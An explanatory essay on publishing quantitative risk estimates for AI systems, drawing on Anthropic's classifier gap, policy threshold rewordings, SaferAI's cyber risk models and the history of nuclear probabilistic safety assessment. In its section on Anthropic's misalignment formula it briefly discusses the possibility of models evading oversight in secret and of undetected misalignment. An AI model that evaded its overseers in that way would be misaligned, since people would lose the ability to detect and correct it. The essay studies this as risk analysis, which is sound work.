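The other revised rating concerns biological weapons, where Anthropic had been wrong about its own safeguards. In February it listed classifiers among the protections on its most capable models. These are automated filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build such a weapon. In August it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

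The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search every message sent in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in practice. It also thinks other gaps like this one are now more likely to exist, and it changed its assessment of the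 risk in February from "very low" to "low".

The correction was candid, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large it was, because the new assessment could mean twice the risk or a hundred times. A published count of safeguard failures wouldn't have revealed the problem any sooner, because the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records Anthropic would have used for the count.

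Predicting the discovery of a months-long gap would have been more useful. Suppose that in February Anthropic had put the chance of discovering one within the next half-year at 5%, and a critic had put it at 50%. The discovery in April would then have favoured the critic's estimate by ten to one and given readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence in its other safeguards.

### What an outsider can hold Anthropic to

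Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains several commitments that an outsider can check without a risk number. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, log each change to the policy, and commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. It must also either keep its safeguards consistent with its descriptions of them or report noteworthy departures and explain what they mean for the overall risk. The August disclosure about the classifiers is the kind of report this last rule should produce. In that case, a factual claim about a safeguard did more for accountability than the risk rating did.

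Anthropic's policy attaches no consequence to a rise in a risk rating from "very low" to "low", so an outsider can't call such a rise a broken promise. Extra duties begin only if Anthropic itself judges that AI systems like its own pose a "high" risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must then analyse its competitors' models and safeguards. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must also approve the report.

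In both February and August, Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit test. This may well be correct, since a low risk can be worth taking. But the public doesn't know what risk rating would have led to a different decision.

Outside review helps less than it could. The yearly review covers procedure, not whether the risk assessments are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report but hadn't requested one for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version.

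### When a limit starts to bind

Even a clear limit fails if the developer rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

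Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that it couldn't specify the right tests and safeguards far in advance, so it now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. It concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as one.

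Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A critic would have to prove what Anthropic believed about its rivals to show that it had broken either commitment.

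thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argues that the change broke promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. Earlier revisions had also loosened the policy. Anthropic's own log records that in May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its enhanced security standard had to stop, where it had previously excluded only those working for a state. That was the same month in which it first released models with those enhanced protections.

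By July, the policy had reached Version 3.4 (2026), and Anthropic had reworded two capability thresholds. The novel weapons threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams of moderate means. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification. But Anthropic's models would arguably have met the old threshold, since according to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that they may significantly help the relevant groups without meeting the new one.

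thezvi thinks that developers should honour a threshold even when they believe that a particular case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. Yet thezvi doesn't want thresholds that can never loosen, since developers would then never dare to set strict ones. This is a fair point about numbers too. A company that fixes a limit of 1 in 10,000 for ever, before anyone can estimate the risk well, will either choose the limit badly or make sure that its estimates always come in below it.

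Supporters of numbers usually argue that changes to them are easier to notice. If Northfield moved its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, everyone would see that it had loosened the limit tenfold. With "significantly help" and "functionally substitute", readers have to compare the definitions and then argue about whether anything changed.

Anthropic's other reworded threshold, which concerns automated AI research and contains a number, suggests that this reply is only partly right. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The later wording sets the threshold at double the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate it, and counts only the speedup that results from automation. Both versions use a factor of two, but a change in the starting pace or in what counts as automation could move the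 threshold without changing that factor. Readers therefore need to check the wording around a number as closely as the number itself.

Noticing a change doesn't reverse it either. xAI removed its pass marks even though they were exact and public. Anthropic's argument about competitors would also apply to a numeric tolerance, and a company that believed it would probably abandon the number. But the company could publish two limits, such as 1 in 10,000 a year if its rivals accept the same limit and 1 in 1,000 if they don't. The gap would be the extra risk it was willing to impose on everyone because of competition. In its current policy, Anthropic accepts that there may be such a gap but doesn't indicate its size.

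A developer could also make its limits harder to change when it suits the developer. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. A developer could commit to a notice period and to applying the old limit to any model already under assessment. For a year after each change, it could report its estimate against both the old and new limits. Anthropic did something similar for an estimate when it later corrected February's rating.

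## What has to be published beside the number?

Suppose Northfield announces that its model, Heron, will lead to 0.002 biological attacks a year, or one every 500 years. On its own, this figure gives an outsider nothing to check. The outsider also needs the risk model behind it, which here has the same three factors as the simple one applied to xAI's pass mark:

2 attempts a year × 5% chance that safeguards fail × 2% chance of success = 0.002 attacks a year

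Once Northfield publishes the factors, different people can challenge each one. An intelligence analyst may know of more than two groups a year that try to make a biological weapon. A security tester can try to get past the filters and see whether more than 1 in 20 attempts work. A biologist can judge whether 2% is reasonable for someone who has instructions but little laboratory experience.

Very different situations can also produce the same total. Twenty attempts a year, safeguards that fail 0.5% of the time and a 2% chance of success give 0.002 attacks a year. So do two attempts a year, safeguards that fail half the time and a 0.2% chance of success. Losing the safeguards altogether would raise the risk to 0.4 attacks a year in the first case but only to 0.004 in the second.

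### How far the estimate moves

Northfield's three values are partly guesswork, so it should also publish a plausible range for each. A sensitivity analysis varies the values within those ranges to see how far the result moves. The simplest kind varies one value at a time and keeps the others at their central estimates.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Attacks a year | Highest result ÷ lowest |
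|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.001 to 0.004 | 4 |
| Safeguard failure | 5% | 1% to 30% | 0.0004 to 0.012 | 30 |
| Success | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 10 |
| All three together | | | 0.00005 to 0.06 | 1,200 |

Doubling any of the factors doubles the risk, so safeguard failure moves the result most only because Northfield knows least about it. A company could hide such uncertainty by claiming, without evidence, that its safeguards fail between 4% and 6% of the time. The range for all three factors together would then shrink from 1,200-fold to 60-fold, even though the safeguards were no better. The ranges therefore need as much justification as the central values.

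Northfield can also work out how wrong each value would have to be for the risk to exceed its tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.005 attacks a year and only one factor changes, the risk reaches that limit at five attempts a year, a 5% chance of success or a 12.5% rate of safeguard failure. Five attempts is beyond Northfield's range for that factor and 5% is at the top of its range, but 12.5% is well within the range for safeguard failure. Outside testers should therefore start with the safeguards, which are also easier to test than an estimate of the number of terrorists.

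Suppose Northfield had a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological filters, and one attempt in ten went through it. The overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, and the risk would be 0.0058 attacks a year, which is over the limit. A sensitivity analysis would have shown readers how much the risk estimate depended on there being no such gap, though it wouldn't have revealed the gap itself.

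The widest range in the table, from one attack every 20,000 years to one every 17, exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three factors would have to be at their extremes together. If Northfield's analysts are 90% confident in each factor's range, their errors are unrelated, and the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, the 90% range for the result is about 0.0002 to 0.015 attacks a year. Safeguard failure accounts for about three-fifths of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

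Under the same assumptions, the average is about 0.004, twice the 0.002 that Northfield gets by multiplying its central values, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones lower it. Northfield could honestly publish either figure, so it has to say which kind it chose. If the errors are related, the range is even wider. For example, a new trick for getting past the filters could both defeat the safeguards and attract more attackers.

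### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI has built risk models of this kind for cyberattacks, with many more factors. It describes the method in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and applies it in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The work starts with choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The options SaferAI considered gave 560 combinations, of which it kept nine, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In one of them, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

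SaferAI then turns each scenario into a formula:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model splits the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as getting into a network and moving through it. An attacker has to succeed at every step in the model, so the overall chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each step, given success at the one before.

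The next thing to publish is the baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI estimates that there are most likely 10 criminal groups, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. It started from about 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software that other criminals supply. It assumed that about a third are groups of the right size, 40% of those attack companies of the size in the scenario, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw.

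Because SaferAI published this calculation and not just the result, 10, a reader can find fault with it. A third of 700 is 233, but SaferAI continues with 200. It uses 29% for the most likely value and 32% for both ends of the range. These slips barely change the result. The 40% for groups that both steal and encrypt matters more, because SaferAI's sources gave figures between 30% and 96% that measured different things. SaferAI chose the one it found "most directly usable". A reader who prefers 80% can double the number of groups.

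SaferAI estimates that each group most likely makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying this by its estimate of the number of groups gives 2,000 attempts a year using the most likely values, 75 using the low ends and 20,000 using the high ends. The estimate is therefore very uncertain even before it accounts for AI.

Murray and colleagues also tested their review process. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and an expert may recognise a bad estimate without knowing the right one.

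To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI links the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. SaferAI asks experts what value a factor would have if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. In a version of the Delphi method, the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons with each other, and then answer again.

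Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers would be 50 estimates per expert. SaferAI invited 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible results.

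Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, SaferAI has a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI as of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, it lowered the expected damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values that had raised the baseline's average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the method, but a reader who saw only the totals would have taken all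 of it as real.

In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by no more than 6% on average. But the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

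The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same value for every level of difficulty. In an earlier study with eleven experts, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI published every individual estimate without names. This lets readers spot odd answers and recalculate without them.

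SaferAI's sensitivity analysis separately estimates how much each of four factors contributes to the increase in risk and to the uncertainty. It calculates each factor's share of the increase by comparing logarithms. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success eightfold, the risk would rise 16-fold, and three-quarters of the increase would be attributed to the chance of success. Across the nine scenarios, no single factor consistently explained most of the increase, and all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

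Those four factors leave out safeguard failure, which dominated Northfield's estimate. SaferAI instead assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. For Heron, this would mean setting safeguard failure to 100%, which raises the estimate from 0.002 to 0.04. Murray and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that determined attackers could currently get past most safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Without that factor, a developer can't use the models to estimate how much it reduces risk by strengthening its safeguards, which it needs to know before a release.

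The risk models also leave out improvements in defence, handle rare and extreme losses poorly, and cover too few scenarios to give a total for cyber risk. They go out of date quickly, since Anthropic has now released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it considers one of its two strongest models for cyber tasks. SaferAI itself advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

It publishes them anyway because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. They also make a risk model easier to refute, since events can clearly contradict a prediction that damage will rise tenfold. One of SaferAI's models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect companies that track such attacks to be able to see the change. For now, the published steps and assumptions are more useful than the totals.

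### Anthropic's formula without numbers

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic gives its analysis of misalignment a similar structure. It divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment and expresses each as a product:

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm × unmitigated fraction

The unmitigated fraction is the share of the harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. Anthropic states its estimates in words, not numbers, and argues for them. For misalignment it has already observed, it considers the probability high but the expected harm and the unmitigated fraction low. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, it considers the probability very low and the unmitigated fraction somewhat low.

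The formula is useful even without numbers. It shows that Anthropic thinks the kind of misalignment it knows about does little harm and that it would prevent most of that harm. It also shows that Anthropic doesn't think misalignment is rare, so a critic can concentrate on the first two claims.

If the fraction of harm left unmitigated is described only as "low", a critic can't calculate how much the risk would rise if Anthropic failed to prevent any of the harm. The fraction would then be 1, making the risk 100 times higher if "low" had meant 1%, but only five times higher if it had meant 20%. Differences of interpretation also multiply. Suppose one reader takes a very low probability to mean 1 in 10,000 and a somewhat low fraction to mean 10%, while another takes them to mean 1 in 100 and 40%. For the same expected harm, the second reader's risk is 400 times the first's.

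Several of Anthropic's ratings rely on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight in secret. Readers can see this in its written argument but might miss it in a table of numbers. If the claim is wrong, undetected misalignment is more probable and Anthropic would prevent less of the harm. If the probability rose tenfold and the unmitigated fraction rose fourfold, the risk would rise 40-fold. An analyst who changed one factor at a time would miss this combined effect.

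The verbal ratings in Anthropic's other documents also omit the size of changes. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned AI actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of a document on its new models to match a later section. A careful reader could have found that contradiction without numbers.

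Anthropic could publish a wide range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", even if it has no data from which to calculate the probability of misalignment it hasn't detected. A precise number would be misleading in that case, but a wide range would show how little Anthropic knows and still give readers more information than "very low".

### A minimum list

A developer that publishes a risk estimate has to define the harm, its size, the period and the baseline. It should also publish at least the following.

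| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The risk model, with its formula | They can repeat the calculation and notice missing steps. |
| A central value and a range for each factor | They can identify exactly which value they dispute. |
| Whether the main figure is an average, a most likely value or an upper limit | These can differ greatly, as Northfield's 0.002 and 0.004 do. |
| The evidence for each value, with anonymous individual estimates where experts supplied it | They can trust a measured failure rate more than a guess, and recalculate without odd answers. |
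| Which safeguards the estimate assumes, what traffic they cover and when someone last checked them | A gap in the safeguards can make the whole estimate wrong. |
| Assumptions that affect several factors | Changing one factor at a time understates what happens if such an assumption is false. |
| A sensitivity analysis, with the value at which each factor would breach the tolerance | They can see which assumptions to test first. |
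| The harms and routes to harm that the estimate leaves out | They won't mistake part of the risk for all of it. |
| The models covered, the date and any change of method, with the previous estimate recalculated | They can tell whether the risk changed or only the calculation. |

Developers could meet these requirements without adopting a common method. They may have to withhold details that would help attackers and show those details only to an independent assessor, as Anthropic (2025) did when it gave METR the redacted parts of its trial report.

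Publishing all this can inform the public as well as specialists. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the reports but now welcomes them, found almost all of it meaningfully new. Few members of the public will read it, but they can learn from people who do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the higher misalignment rating to general readers on the day the report came out. A day later, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) picked out what mattered to people who work in cybersecurity.

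These summaries could be no clearer than the verbal ratings they were based on. A quick summary also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the analysis. Checking takes much longer, and SaferAI's difficulty in recruiting experts suggests that few qualified people have the time.

Developers should therefore make their estimates quick to check and easy to summarise. They could publish the calculation as a spreadsheet in which anyone can change the values, and put a short statement at the front of the report. Northfield's might read: "We expect Heron to lead to about 0.002 biological attacks a year, though the true figure is probably between 0.0002 and 0.015. We are least sure how often our filters fail. If they fail more than 12.5% of the time, the risk is above our limit."

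## What did publishing nuclear risk numbers do for accountability?

In 1975 the US government published an estimate of how often nuclear reactors would melt down, and regulators, plant owners and critics have argued about such estimates ever since. Publication helped outsiders find errors, and once it led the regulator to withdraw its claims. But it had these effects mainly when people could examine the parts of a calculation. There is much less evidence that publishing the totals made anyone accountable.

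### What a safety assessment calculates

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), called a probabilistic risk assessment in the US, starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe. An event tree then sets out what could happen next, such as whether the reactor shuts down and whether the emergency pump supplies enough water. Engineers use a fault tree to estimate each system's chance of failure from records of broken pumps and valves and of mistakes by staff, so they can make an estimate even for a system that has never failed as a whole.

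Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pump then fails one time in 50, and its backup fails one time in 100. The frequency of core damage by this route is

1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1 in 5 million per reactor-year

The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of every route that ends in core damage. A Level 1 study stops there. A Level 2 study also estimates the release of radioactivity from the containment building, and a Level 3 study adds the resulting deaths and illness, which depend on the weather and on how many people live nearby.

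The 1 in 100 has to be the backup's chance of failing when the first pump has already failed. If one flood could disable both pumps, which engineers call a common cause failure, that chance might be 1 in 5. The answer would then be 1 in 250,000, 20 times higher.

### The meteor comparison

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, was the first major probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) of nuclear reactors. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, had started it before the NRC took over. According to the NRC's own short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

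Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melted core each year, though the most likely result was no deaths. In the executive summary, the team mainly compared reactor accidents with other hazards. They estimated the yearly chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million, the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre. They found other accidents and natural disasters about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

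These comparisons counted only people who died soon after an accident, not those who would die of cancer years later. The summary put the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. It left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable, although comparing the risk with that from meteors encourages readers to accept it.

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings about the study and its summary, and in July 1977 the Commission appointed seven experts to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had too little data for many of its inputs, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt badly with common cause failures. Other faults made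 reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers could not tell which faults mattered more, so they could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

The industry's analysts disagreed about how serious this was. *WASH-1400* (1981) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, accepted that the bounds might be too narrow, but not "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but also found that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. An analyst could therefore believe that reactors were safer than Rasmussen's team had estimated and still think the team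 had been much too confident.

Lewis and colleagues also found it very hard to follow any calculation through the study, which made proper peer review difficult. When the Commission released the study, it said that it had received more than 1,800 pages of comments and considered them all carefully. But Lewis and colleagues found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.

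In January 1979 the Commission's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the study, and to look for past decisions that had relied on the study's figures. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

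This is the clearest example of accountability in the nuclear record. A public agency used a number to reassure people, outsiders objected, and the agency publicly retracted the claim. But the retraction took more than three years, a congressman's intervention and a year's work by an expert panel. It also depended on access to the full study, since nobody could have found these faults in the summary.

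### The warning inside the study

Hendrie reported that the Commission still supported wider use of the method, which Lewis and colleagues considered sound where there were enough data. Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the Commission was neglecting the study's most useful results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed a great deal to the risk, but the Commission's research and rules didn't adequately reflect this.

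Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and that this restored its reputation. Robert Bernero, a Commission official, said in 1983 that the nuclear community had focused too much on using PSA to set safety goals and had neglected uses that had anticipated such an accident. His remark appears in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critique by a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group.

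The study's list of ways reactors could fail was more valuable than its comparison of the risks from reactors and meteors, which had been the subject of public argument.

### Limits and plant-by-plant estimates

In 1986 the Commission nevertheless adopted numerical safety goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer deaths. About 35 in 100,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 2.9 million.

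Lochbaum took 0.1% of the 95,644 accidental deaths in the United States in 1997 and concluded that the Commission would tolerate about 95 deaths a year from reactor accidents. This is a mistake, because the total would be that high only if every American lived next to a reactor. But he reasonably complained that neither the public nor Congress had explicitly approved the goals. The goals also limit the risk to each person nearby, so they don't directly limit how many people one accident may kill. Critics could raise these points because the 0.1% limit was public and specific.

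The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next big study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and corrected some of the earlier faults. It included distributions that showed how uncertain its results were. The Commission also asked for a peer review of the April 1989 draft because it expected the results to influence policy, and it published the final version in 1990.

Even a very uncertain estimate can be useful, as a 2001 industry paper by the Electric Power Research Institute shows. Markley (2001) passed the paper on to the Commission's safety advisers in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. Drawing on NUREG-1150, the paper put the yearly risk of prompt death for people within a mile of a plant at between 0.000004 and 0.004 per 100,000. The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest but only about a ninth of what the safety goal allows. The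 range covers differences between plants and a rough allowance for accidents that the models may have missed. If that allowance is large enough, plants anywhere in the range meet the goal.

Few plants had a study this thorough. In Generic Letter 88-20, issued in November 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every owner to examine its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. One aim was to understand the probability of core damage more quantitatively (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1996). Owners submitted 75 studies covering 108 reactors, which the Commission summarised in *Individual plant examination program* (NUREG-1560). The studies covered internal events such as equipment failures and flooding, but not fires inside the plant.

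The core damage frequencies varied widely, but readers couldn't use them to rank plants by safety. Camp, Dingman and colleagues reviewed the same submissions in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* and found that modelling assumptions significantly affected the estimates, along with plant design and operation.

### Identical plants, different numbers

Lochbaum tested the studies by comparing plants that should have had nearly the same risk. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share the same blueprints. At Callaway, the most likely route to core damage was a burst pipe that flooded Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room, but its owner considered a flood there one-tenth as likely to damage the core. The two estimates for a leak from a small pipe differed by a factor of 20.

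The leak ranked fifth on Callaway's list of risks and eighteenth on Wolf Creek's. This difference is more worrying than a difference in totals, because the Commission had decided in 1979 that PSA was safer to use for ranking risks than for measuring overall risk. An owner who spends money on the top few risks would make different choices depending on who did the analysis.

Lochbaum makes too much of the difference between another pair of reactors, Indian Point 2 and 3 in New York. Their core damage frequencies differed by only 27%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. But he is right that the Commission had no standard for these studies. Owners didn't even define core damage the same way. Some used the water level in the reactor vessel, and others used the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel.

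His most pointed example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns two plants of similar design. The Authority estimated core damage frequency at 1 in 26,525 a year for Sequoyah and 1 in 3,030 for the newer Watts Bar. The Watts Bar figure was more than three times the Commission's working goal of 1 in 10,000. The Authority then recalculated it as 1 in 12,500, within the goal.

Lochbaum accuses the owner of adjusting the model until the plant passed. This may be unfair, since the first estimate could have been too pessimistic or the owner could have improved the plant. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell which of these happened.

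Lochbaum made a stronger case against the estimate for a single component. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that stops the nuclear reaction if the control rods fail. One owner, Pennsylvania Power & Light, estimated a 1 in 16,666 chance that this system would fail when needed. If that estimate held for all 35 such reactors in the country, and each tested the system every one to three months, they would together find one failure every 40 to 119 years on average. Lochbaum found three reports of disabled systems between December 1996 and August 1998. At one plant, the system had not worked for at least 13 years.

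His search was quick, and an estimate for one company's reactors may not apply to other companies' reactors, but one of the three reports came from that company's own Susquehanna plant. He could check the estimate because the company had published a figure for the component and plant owners had to report such failures to the Commission, which kept the reports in a public reading room. No outsider could have tested the core damage frequency this way.

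### The regulator's advisers reply

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Commission, replied in October 2000 in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"*. It rejected Lochbaum's claim that misuse of flawed studies was increasing the danger to the public. For instance, he had counted more than a thousand regulatory violations a year without considering how much they mattered. The committee cited research that found only about 8% of violations of plants' design requirements in 1990, and 1% in 1998, had any significance for safety.

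The committee argued that sister plants often have real differences in equipment, procedures and control rooms. It gave the example of St. Lucie in Florida, where one reactor has a different fuel layout and many more control rods than the other. This doesn't explain the case of Callaway and Wolf Creek. The committee accepted that the results also depend on who does the analysis, and it agreed that some studies were deficient and that the industry needed quality standards. But it thought the Commission was very unlikely to rely on a bad study, because its staff examine a study more closely when more depends on it.

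Under that defence, the public has to trust checks it can't see. Lochbaum had used studies from the early 1990s because the owners' later updates weren't public. The committee acknowledged that people might therefore lack confidence in decisions based on risk, and wrote, "This situation should be rectified." The following year, Markley noted that the industry's paper on the benefits of PSA didn't appear to address this concern well either. After the September 2001 attacks, the Commission withdrew plant information for security reasons, which made access even harder.

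Quality control of probabilistic safety assessments (PSAs) improved more than access to them did. A speaker told a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting that every owner had begun to have its PSA peer reviewed, although groups of plant owners ran most of the reviews. In 2004 and 2005, thirty years after the first study, the commission tried out a formal PSA standard at five plants.

### Turning a PSA into a colour

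The public does see one product of these calculations, the colour that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives to most faults inspectors find in a plant. The Commission has assigned these colours since 2000 under its inspection programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, and it lists changes to that programme among the uses of PSA. For faults that affect the reactor's safety systems, the colour depends mainly on how much the fault raised the core damage frequency.

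| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Significance for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Then and Now* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump that turns out to have been broken for some time. Suppose the plant's normal core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 a year, and 9 in 100,000 without the pump. If the pump was out of action for six months, the increase averaged over the year is

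(9 − 5) in 100,000 × 0.5 = 2 in 100,000

The fault is rated yellow. If the pump had been broken for only a month, the increase would be about 3 in a million, and the fault would be white. Any rating worse than green can bring extra inspections, a consequence the owner doesn't control.

These ratings use words much like Anthropic's, but here "very low" has a published definition. An owner who disputes a yellow rating has to argue about how long the pump was broken or how much that matters, rather than whether "substantial" is too strong a word.

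The colour ratings are still only as accurate as the PSA. Each colour covers a tenfold range, so if the model understated every frequency tenfold, the yellow fault above would be rated white. Subtracting one estimate from another removes an error that adds the same amount to both, but not one that shrinks both by the same factor.

Canada does more to publish totals. Its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, requires PSAs, and the operator Ontario Power Generation publishes summaries for its Darlington and Pickering plants. These show the estimated frequency of severe core damage next to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Residents can see whether the company claims to meet its limit, which Americans can't do when an update is unpublished. But the summaries don't contain the full fault trees, so they wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over Watts Bar.

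### What changed because of the numbers

PSA helped engineers find faults. The Commission wrote in 1984 that almost every study of a particular plant had identified deficiencies in its design or operation (quoted in Lochbaum). The advisory committee credits PSA with the requirement that backup water pumps start automatically, and says it was partly responsible for rules on what plants must do if they lose all power. According to the industry's paper, some owners found that the seals on their main coolant pumps could leak after a loss of power, and added other ways to cool the seals.

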